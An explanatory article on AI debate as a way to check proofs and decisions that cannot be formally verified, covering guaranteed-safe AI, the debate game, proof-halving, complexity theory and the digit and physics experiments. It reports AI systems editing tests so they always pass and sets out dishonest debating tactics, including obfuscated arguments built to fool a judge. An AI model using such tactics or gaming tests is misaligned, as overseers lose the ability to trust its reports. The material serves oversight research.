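# Debate as a way to check AI-generated proofs and decisions that cannot be formally verified

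## Why can some AI-generated proofs and decisions not be formally verified?

AI debate is a way to check the work of AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a claim, such as "this proof is correct" or "this treatment is the better one", and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner after looking closely at only a small part of the argument. Mathematics and software engineering already have a stricter check, formal verification, in which a computer program confirms that a conclusion follows from stated axioms and definitions. There is little reason to hold a debate where formal verification works, so the case for debate depends on how much important work cannot be formally verified. Researchers disagree about how much that is.

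### Formal and informal proof

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which mix ordinary prose with symbols and leave steps for the reader to fill in. Phrases such as "clearly", "by a standard argument" and "the other case is similar" mark steps that the author expects a trained reader to be able to fill in. A formal proof includes every step and is written in an artificial language with a fixed grammar. Each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules, so a program can check the proof without understanding the subject.

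A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, one of the best known, the user enters definitions and a theorem and then builds the proof, while the software fills in routine steps. A small core program accepts or rejects the result. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports over 100,000 machine-checked theorems in Lean and over 23,000 in MetaMath, an older system. It also notes that checking a proof takes little computation. One MetaMath checker has 300 lines of code, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof takes much more computation, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length.

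### Where formal checking runs out

The most common obstacle is that nobody has translated the argument into a language a program can check. Suppose an AI writes an eighty-page prose proof that relies on a theorem from the 1970s which no one has entered into Lean. Before a program can check the new proof, someone has to formalise the old theorem and whatever it depends on. Much mathematics is in this position, including some of the AI-written mathematics that appeared in 2026. Software has the same problem. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the formally verified operating-system core seL4 as the product of "gargantuan effort".

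This obstacle is a matter of effort, and the effort required has been falling. Researchers are building AI systems that translate prose into formal language, a task called autoformalization. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the main proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, reported in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. That figure is now old, and it measures something slightly different from translation, since miniF2F problems are already stated in formal language. Still, the case for debate should not rest on the translation problem alone.

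Even with better translation, a formal statement may not express what its author meant. For example, the claim that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n never exceeds 1, however large n is, is false, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is already 13/12. But suppose the person typing it into Lean forgets to specify fractions and leaves everything as whole numbers. Whole-number division in Lean rounds down, so every term is 0 and the sum is 0 for every n. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the sum never exceeds 1. The proof is correct, but it proves a true statement about rounded division instead of the intended claim about fractions. Proof checkers don't compare the formal statement with what its author meant, so a person has to do that to catch the mistake.

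A mathematician would quickly spot the slip in this toy case, but a whole task is harder to specify correctly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who advocate formal methods, consider what it would take to specify that a chatbot never gives "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about edge cases of harm. A developer could instead require that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

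Other claims cannot be formally verified because they depend on evidence and judgment. A doctor choosing between two treatments must decide whether the patients in a clinical trial resemble the one being treated. A policy adviser has to weigh studies that conflict. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices that a reasonable colleague might have made differently, and it has to follow rules that its instructions don't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. A program can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but someone must still judge whether the statistical model suits the data. Li and colleagues note that even an expert would find the finished project very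 hard to assess directly.

### The case for demanding proof anyway

Some researchers conclude from the dangers of advanced AI that society should require proof wherever the stakes are high, and should redesign systems until proof becomes possible. The physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro take the strongest position. They argue that an AI system much more capable than people could deceive human reviewers and find any weaknesses in its keepers' software and hardware, but still could not prove a false theorem. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could let an untrusted system find proofs and use a simple, reliable machine to check them. The guarantee would hold whatever the untrusted system's aims were.

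Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write specifications with AI assistance. AI systems would then write programs together with proofs that the programs meet those specifications, a combination known as proof-carrying code. Hardware would run only programs that come with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that building artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

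Dalrymple and colleagues defend a broader and somewhat softer programme under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

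One argument against relying on tests is that their results carry over only as long as conditions stay like those in the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Bridge engineering is a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

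### The objection from the physical and social world

Andrew Dickson raised the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that worry people occur in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's onboard software would not fail because of bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not crash the computer. According to one analysis he cites, software faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect verification would not reduce the other four-fifths.

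Formal verification looks even harder in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together over a period of years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for twenty minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Similarly, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposals call for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For misinformation, it is not even clear what to simulate, because a chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or a private email, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

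The advocates reply that a guarantee does not require a precise prediction, because a deliberately cautious model can leave many details open as long as everything it does assert is true. For the virus, Ammann suggests comparing every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This could guarantee that a virus will not infect people without requiring anyone to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. In a comment on her post, Omohundro proposed a simpler safeguard, a DNA synthesis machine that provably makes only the sequences on an approved list.

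His proposal answers Dickson's example, but the proof covers only the lock on the machine. A biosafety board still has to decide which sequences belong on the list, and it would have to do so from evidence, without a theorem.

Dalrymple and colleagues account for faulty models by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps according to the model, then the system stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but about 37% over 1,000, which helps to explain why they suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but someone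 still has to judge whether those assumptions are true and estimate ε.

By 2025 the two camps disagreed less than their titles suggest. Ammann wrote that guaranteed-safe methods suit domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She did not consider them promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. A critic commenting under her post complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the general danger of AI to argue that it is important. The critic called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and funded projects were under way to test it.

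The largest of those projects, Safeguarded AI, changed course soon afterwards. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, which Dalrymple founded and Ammann now directs. ARIA had planned to award £18 million to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities, but its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that strand as cancelled. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to spend the effort on the modelling and verification tools themselves. In 2026 ARIA expected the first applications to come in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people can write down fairly exactly what a system should do. ARIA is still investing in formal methods, but the change does not bring medical advice or a research report any closer to formal proof.

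Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate and was until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that even successful research would not let people specify the goals of a superintelligent system exactly, at least not before it is too late. He hopes safety will not need such a precise target. His view is only a partial objection to the guaranteed-safe programme, which aims to rule out dangerous states rather than specify everything that people want. Irving also values formal proof. His new research organisation, Resolution, plans to automate theoretical work on AI safety, partly because AI systems can use a program to check whether their proofs are correct.

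### Checking by judgment: the basic terms

When a proof or decision cannot be formally verified, a person or another AI system has to judge it, and the work is often beyond their ability. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot judge directly.

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to check AI-generated proofs and decisions that cannot be formally verified. The debater on the correct side of a claim is called honest, and the other dishonest. The judge, who cannot solve the original problem unaided, decides between them. Each debater is meant to point the judge to weak spots in the other's case until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

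Experimenters compare debate with consultancy to find out whether having an opponent helps the judge. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

The theory of debate borrows from computer science the interactive proof, a protocol in which a limited verifier questions a more powerful prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. The protocol needs both completeness, which means that true claims can be made to win, and soundness, which means that false claims are very likely to lose. A judge who accepted every claim would give perfect completeness but no soundness. In the demanding version that Li and colleagues state for debate, the defender of a true claim can always win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent of a false claim can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules,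 whatever the defender does. "Overwhelming probability" is a weaker guarantee than Lean offers, and both properties depend on the judge answering the final small question correctly.

How reliable a debate needs to be depends on its use. A developer may use debate to train a model. The debaters argue over many questions, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and the model may never debate after it is deployed. Someone else may use debate to check a single output, such as a proof or a treatment recommendation, before relying on it.

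Some debate protocols guarantee only that honesty wins on average over a range of questions. According to Li and colleagues, that is enough to ensure that debaters who learn to maximise their win rate end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions. But a hospital that must act on one recommendation still needs some reason to think that its own question is not in that fraction. Li and colleagues designed their protocol to give a guarantee for each individual question, provided that the argument breaks down into parts in a suitable way.

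Small errors can also do harm in training. According to the same paper, AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. In some of those cases, the systems also became dishonest on tasks unrelated to code.

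## How can a judge check a whole argument by examining one part of it?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the debate game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
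5. The debaters receive their rewards. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Each debater chooses its own answer, and neither is told to lie. If honest answers win debates, both debaters should learn to give the true answer. The same AI model can play both sides, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, which keeps the sides about equally strong. Human verdicts are expensive, so a second model can learn to predict them and judge most of the training debates.

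Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. Her opponent, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, so the debate should continue, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one debater has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Alice cannot switch her answer to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

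### Why one line of argument can stand for the rest

The exchange about Alaska and Bali leaves out most of the relevant considerations, including the beaches, the flights and the time of year. Every statement has many possible replies, each with replies of its own, and together they form a tree far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through this tree, from the question down to a statement that the judge can assess.

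That path is informative because both debaters chose it to win. If Alice had a better objection to Bali on another branch, she should have used it. When a strong debater loses on the branch it preferred, the judge has reason to think it would have lost on the others too. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot tell which moves were good but can count the score at the end, and the winner of even one game is probably the better player.

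The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar needs an answer to every objection, so the opponent can win with one objection that holds. The rules add to this advantage by letting a debater expose one flaw and ignore everything else the other side said, whereas a team in competitive debating loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. If the claim is true, a debater with a false answer loses when both sides make their best available moves, so the best strategy is to start with the true answer.

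Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold for some judges and questions but not others. A follow-up essay, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), suggests that there may be a threshold, though only as an intuition. Debate would help judges who are willing to give up a bias once it is exposed, but it would make judges more biased if they welcome any argument for what they already believe. The essay also warns that debaters who are bad at predicting which arguments will win will give worse answers, because they miss important points.

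### A worked example: a proof with 1,024 steps

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of how a judge can settle a whole argument by following one path through it. Suppose an AI system has written an informal proof with 1,024 steps, each small enough for the judge to check. The system defends the proof, and an opponent says it is wrong.

The defender first arranges the proof as an outline, a format that *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) recommends for human readers. Under each claim, the writer lists the smaller claims that establish it, then proves each of those in the same way, down to whatever level of detail a sceptical reader wants. In the example, each claim divides into two, so the 1,024 single steps are ten levels below the theorem (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

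To make the first division, the defender writes down a midpoint claim, which lists everything that the first 512 steps have established and the remaining steps will use. The theorem now rests on two sub-claims:

- steps 1 to 512 prove the midpoint claim from the original assumptions;
- steps 513 to 1,024 prove the theorem from the original assumptions and the midpoint claim.

If both sub-claims are true, so is the theorem. The opponent must say which one is false, and the debate continues on that sub-claim alone. An opponent who chooses the later sub-claim accepts the earlier one. The defender then divides the disputed sub-claim in the same way, and so on.

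Suppose the only flaw is in step 700, which divides both sides of an equation by a − b although the proof doesn't rule out a = b. An opponent who has spotted this will make the following choices.

| Round | Steps the opponent disputes | Number of steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641 to 768 | 128 |
| 4 | 641 to 704 | 64 |
| 5 | 673 to 704 | 32 |
| 6 | 689 to 704 | 16 |
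| 7 | 697 to 704 | 8 |
| 8 | 697 to 700 | 4 |
| 9 | 699 to 700 | 2 |
| 10 | 700 | 1 |

The judge looks at step 700 and the facts it relies on, sees that a − b might be zero, and rules against the defender. The defender could have tried to save the step by adding "a and b are different" to the first midpoint claim. But that would only have moved the flaw into the first 512 steps, which would no longer prove the midpoint claim, and the opponent would have disputed that half instead.

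The judge has examined ten divisions and one step instead of 1,024 steps. A judge with more time could stop the debate after eight rounds and read the four remaining steps.

Suppose the opponent leads the judge to step 700 and the step is sound. The judge can draw a conclusion about the whole proof from this step because the opponent chose it while trying to find a flaw. If the opponent could have found any flaw that existed, but could lead the judge only to a sound step, then the proof has no flaw. A sound step picked at random would be almost worthless as evidence, because if exactly one step in 1,024 were bad, a random pick would still be sound 99.9% of the time.

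How much the judge learns from checking one step depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose the judge initially gives the proof a 50% chance of being flawed, and the opponent finds a flaw, if there is one, with probability d. If the step the opponent picks is sound, the probability of a flaw falls to (1 − d)/(2 − d). This is zero for a perfect opponent, about 9% for one that finds flaws nine times in ten, and 33% for one that finds them half the time. For an opponent that picks steps at random, it remains almost exactly 50%.

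### What the inference needs

The opponent has to choose the half that contains the flaw in every round. This is easy if it knows where the flaw is. If it has to make a new guess each round and is right 95% of the time, it will reach the flaw in only about 60% of ten-round debates (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Some false arguments have so many parts that even a very capable opponent cannot tell where they go wrong, and this turned out to be a serious problem for debate.

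The judge also has to be right about individual steps, including the hardest ones. If a judge wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred, a correct proof with 1,024 steps will contain about ten that the judge would reject, and a dishonest opponent needs to find only one of them. So a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the judge will do in a debate.

Irving and colleagues consider whether a person could judge steps in mathematics they had never studied. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which the opponent claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The debate narrows to one inference about "functors", a concept from category theory. Both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. The opponent denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge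 who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows, and rules for the defender. The opponent can't then reject one of the earlier statements, because it promised to name the first mistake.

Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about judging a whole argument by one part of it. They asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the judge might miss, such as an unfamiliar word used in two different senses. They left the question to experiment.

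Finally, each division has to be valid, so that the whole claim is true whenever both halves are. Even good textbooks sometimes don't explain why the parts of a proof establish the whole. Lamport examines a respected calculus book's proof that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. The proof picks two points a and b with a < b and shows that f(b) is greater than f(a), but doesn't explain why this proves the result. A trained reader will know that the two points were arbitrary and that this is what "increasing" means. In Lamport's format, every proof has to end by showing that its steps establish the claim above them.

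In a proof, the missing link is usually easy to supply. Arguments from evidence are harder to divide, because a recommendation based on six weak studies may still hold without one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated its confidence in that point. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

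Chance events cause a related problem. Suppose a dishonest debater forecasts a business's next 1,024 days by simulating them one at a time, and each day has an even chance of going well. If every simulated day goes well, the judge will find nothing wrong with any single day, even though 1,024 good days in a row are extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues did not find a natural form of debate that handles such simulations.

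### From NP to PSPACE

Halving can settle disputes over computations far longer than 1,024 steps, and Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe its limits. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the question, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Computer scientists roughly equate polynomial time with practical computation, because an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps takes too long to run even when n is modest.

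Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, which takes a statement and returns true or false. The problems H can solve directly, without any help, form the class P. If a single AI system may propose a solution x for H to check, the judge can handle the class NP. A sudoku puzzle is a familiar example, since a large grid may be very hard to fill in but a completed one is easy to check. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes if

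∃x H(q, x)

where ∃ means "there is". A polynomial-time judge who checks proposed solutions without a debate can go no further than this.

An opponent extends the judge's reach. In the holiday example, the judge cannot check that Alaska is the best destination in the world, but may be able to compare any two destinations. Alice names x, Bob names the strongest rival y he can find, and the judge compares them. Alice can be sure of winning only if

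∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

where ∀ means "for every". In words, there is a destination that the judge would prefer to every rival. With more rounds, the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ …, with Alice choosing the values marked ∃ and Bob those marked ∀. H looks only at the values they chose. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

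PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this. One such problem is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Debates of modest length can settle such problems because each round halves the part of the computation in dispute. A computer with little memory may still run for 2ⁿ steps. If Alice claims that the run ends in "yes", she writes down the contents of the memory at the halfway point, and Bob says which half is wrong. They then repeat this on the half Bob chose, and after n rounds the judge checks the one remaining step. In terms of the formula, there is a midpoint such that, for either half, there is a further midpoint, and so on down to a single step, which is legal. For n = 100, a computer performing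 a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the run, but a debate about it takes 100 rounds.

Counting primes gives a smaller example. There are 172 primes below 1,024, with 97 below 512 and 75 above it. If Alice claims there are 173, she must give the wrong count for one of the two ranges. Bob points to that range, Alice divides it again, and after ten rounds she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add up counts and test that number.

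The theorem requires debaters with unlimited computation. The formula states only that a winning move exists, and a debater still has to find it. To describe the memory correctly at the midpoint of a run with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice would have to carry out half of the run or find a shortcut. The proof assumes that she can do so however much computation that takes, that Bob can always find the faulty half, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem does establish that a limited judge need not be the bottleneck. Later work, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), looks for rules under which the honest debater wins even when both debaters have limited computation.

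Before anyone applied this kind of halving to AI debate, computer scientists developed it to let customers check the results of long programs they pay others to run. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a method by Canetti and colleagues for settling a dispute between two parties who report different results. A referee guides them through a binary search to a single step where they disagree, then runs that step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the general idea of a weak verifier who relies on several provers, one of them honest, to work by Feige and colleagues.

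These disputes are easier to settle than disagreements over prose proofs. The honest party can run the program itself and compare its record with the other party's at each midpoint, so it always knows which half to dispute. An opponent of a prose proof has no program to run and must find the flaw by thinking about the mathematics.

### How little the judge needs to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. It represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other either accepts the result or points to a gate whose output is wrong given its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, then its claimed output and its two inputs.

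For a circuit with 1,024 gates, the judge reads 10 bits to locate the gate and three more to check it, 13 in total. A million gates would require about 23 bits, and a trillion about 43. The opponent names the faulty gate directly, so the debate doesn't need the ten rounds of halving. However, one debater must write out the whole computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that no debate can let the judge read much less. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing what to read at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits. Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. The number of bits is also a poor measure of effort for a human judge, who may need an hour to understand one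 line of a proof.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues included one experiment, which used images because language models were then too weak to hold a useful debate. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. These pixels stood in for the few statements a human judge would have time to hear.

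Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels in the pen strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In each debate, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel from the strokes, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The debaters were search programs that did not learn from their debates. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score them.

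Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four. For each image, Irving and colleagues ran a debate for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the lies won. The score was therefore not just a result of the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten.

The liar had to name its digit before the first move. When it didn't have to commit and could win if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the theory, because a debater who has committed to a claim has fewer ways to escape an objection. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and a 4 often passed for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules contributed to this, because debaters could point only to pixels with ink in them. An honest debater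 therefore couldn't show that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment shows that an honest debater can help a weak judge by choosing good evidence, even when a liar chooses half of what the judge sees. It provides very little evidence about debates in language, where most of what a debater says might be false. In the experiment, a debater could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport one. The judge never had to follow a chain of reasoning or decide whether one claim supported another, and the debaters could test every move on the real judge before making it. Irving and colleagues also did not compare debate with consultancy, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

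OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, also describes a game that used language, with people in all three roles. Only the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. They could tell the judge anything they liked, but each could reveal only one genuine pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might answer that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice can reply that grass would also show green above or below the spot. The lie becomes harder to maintain with each exchange, until Alice reveals a pixel that Bob cannot explain away. According to the post, the honest player tended to win, and the players usually had to limit how quickly the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. These were informal games among colleagues, and the photograph always contained a fact that could settle the dispute. A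 long proof or a medical decision may not contain such a fact.

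## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

The halving method fails if the opponent cannot tell which half of a proof contains the flaw. In theory, a debater with unlimited computation can always tell, but human experts don't have that much. When researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics problems, dishonest debaters found they could win with arguments whose flaws nobody, including themselves, could locate.

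### The physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates they ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

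At first the researchers let debaters write freely and showed the transcripts to crowd workers, who tended to rush. Debates still didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted a method that gave honesty a clear and systematic advantage, rather than a small statistical gain over some baseline.

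### Closing the loopholes

In the early debates, the dishonest debater often ignored a question, pretended not to understand it or asked a new one in return. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round.

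The new format made ambiguous language a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged step true, and the opponent had only 250 characters to explain the ambiguity.

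Barnes and her colleagues responded with cross-examination. Each time an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step has since come under attack, so it cannot choose a meaning that avoids the attack. If it says "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increased. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so in one version for people, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers instead.

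In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described further tactics and the rules they had introduced to stop them.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | A debater can make the next round about which answer the claims really support |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can assess | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |
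| Claiming 99.99% confidence when 98% is right, which looks better 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |
| Relying on two claims when the opponent knows only that they can't both be true | The opponent can say how likely the second claim is if the first is true |

To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions in a test of attention and critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

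### The tactic that survived

Irving, who hired Barnes at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that she kept finding and fixing flaws in the method until she reached one she could not fix. In an early example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Playing the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake when she played the honest debater.

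Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument has four features:

- both debaters know that its conclusion is false;
- a small number of wrong steps, perhaps only one, make it invalid;
- it is too large for a simple search to be likely to find a wrong step;
- neither debater knows where the wrong steps are.

A lying debater can use a general recipe to make an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. The liar picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports each of these points in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

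A liar defending a false claim F can make the flaw hard to find by picking a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. The liar then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these sub-claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

The liar can then split either sub-claim, X, by picking another uncertain statement, B. The new sub-claims are "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each round of splitting doubles the number of sub-claims, but only one is false, so after eight rounds each of the 256 sub-claims has about a 0.4% chance of being the false one.

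The liar can defend a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. If the debaters are copies of the same model, not knowing is an advantage, because the opponent could find any flaw the liar could find. Cross-examination doesn't help, since the liar can commit to all the steps at the start and answer every question about them consistently.

### Two hundred steps and one error

Suppose an AI system supports a false conclusion with an argument of 200 steps. One step is wrong, neither debater knows which, and the judge has time to check only one step. If the critic picks a step at random, the judge has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. Repeatedly halving the argument to narrow the dispute does not improve the odds, because the critic has to guess which half to dispute in every round. With time to check 20 steps, the judge would have a 10% chance of finding the error. A 95% chance would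 require checking 190 steps. If the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument contains one wrong step, checking ten random steps and finding them all sound would lower that estimate only to about 49%.

The honest critic can truthfully tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic would say the same about a sound argument with 200 steps. In both debates, the defender will reply that a critic who knew of an error would point to it, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

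If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic fails to find an error, the debate loses soundness, because the liar in this example wins 99.5% of the time. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the critic insists it contains an error, the debate loses completeness, because a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a correct one. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* suggested that a debate could end undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case. That would keep the judge from endorsing the false conclusion, but true conclusions that need long arguments would also go undecided.

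### Why not distrust long arguments?

Many true conclusions need long arguments, at least when the judge is not an expert. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument for each of two physics answers, and each partial argument already contained around 30 claims. To rule for the honest debater on individual claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The judge would need even more confidence in each step of an argument with 200 steps that must all hold. If errors are independent, a judge who is 99.5% sure of each step should be only 37% sure that the whole argument is sound. To be 90% sure of the whole, the judge would have to be about 99.95% sure of each step.

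These arguments are long partly because an expert may believe something based on a shortcut learned from experience. In a debate, the expert has to justify the shortcut to the judge or argue without it. An honest debater's argument may therefore differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, so the judge cannot use such a difference to identify the liar.

Some obfuscated arguments do look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. An honest debater can show that it has factors by running a standard test for prime numbers and proving that the test works. A liar claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the claims that no factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could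 use that ability to factor the number.

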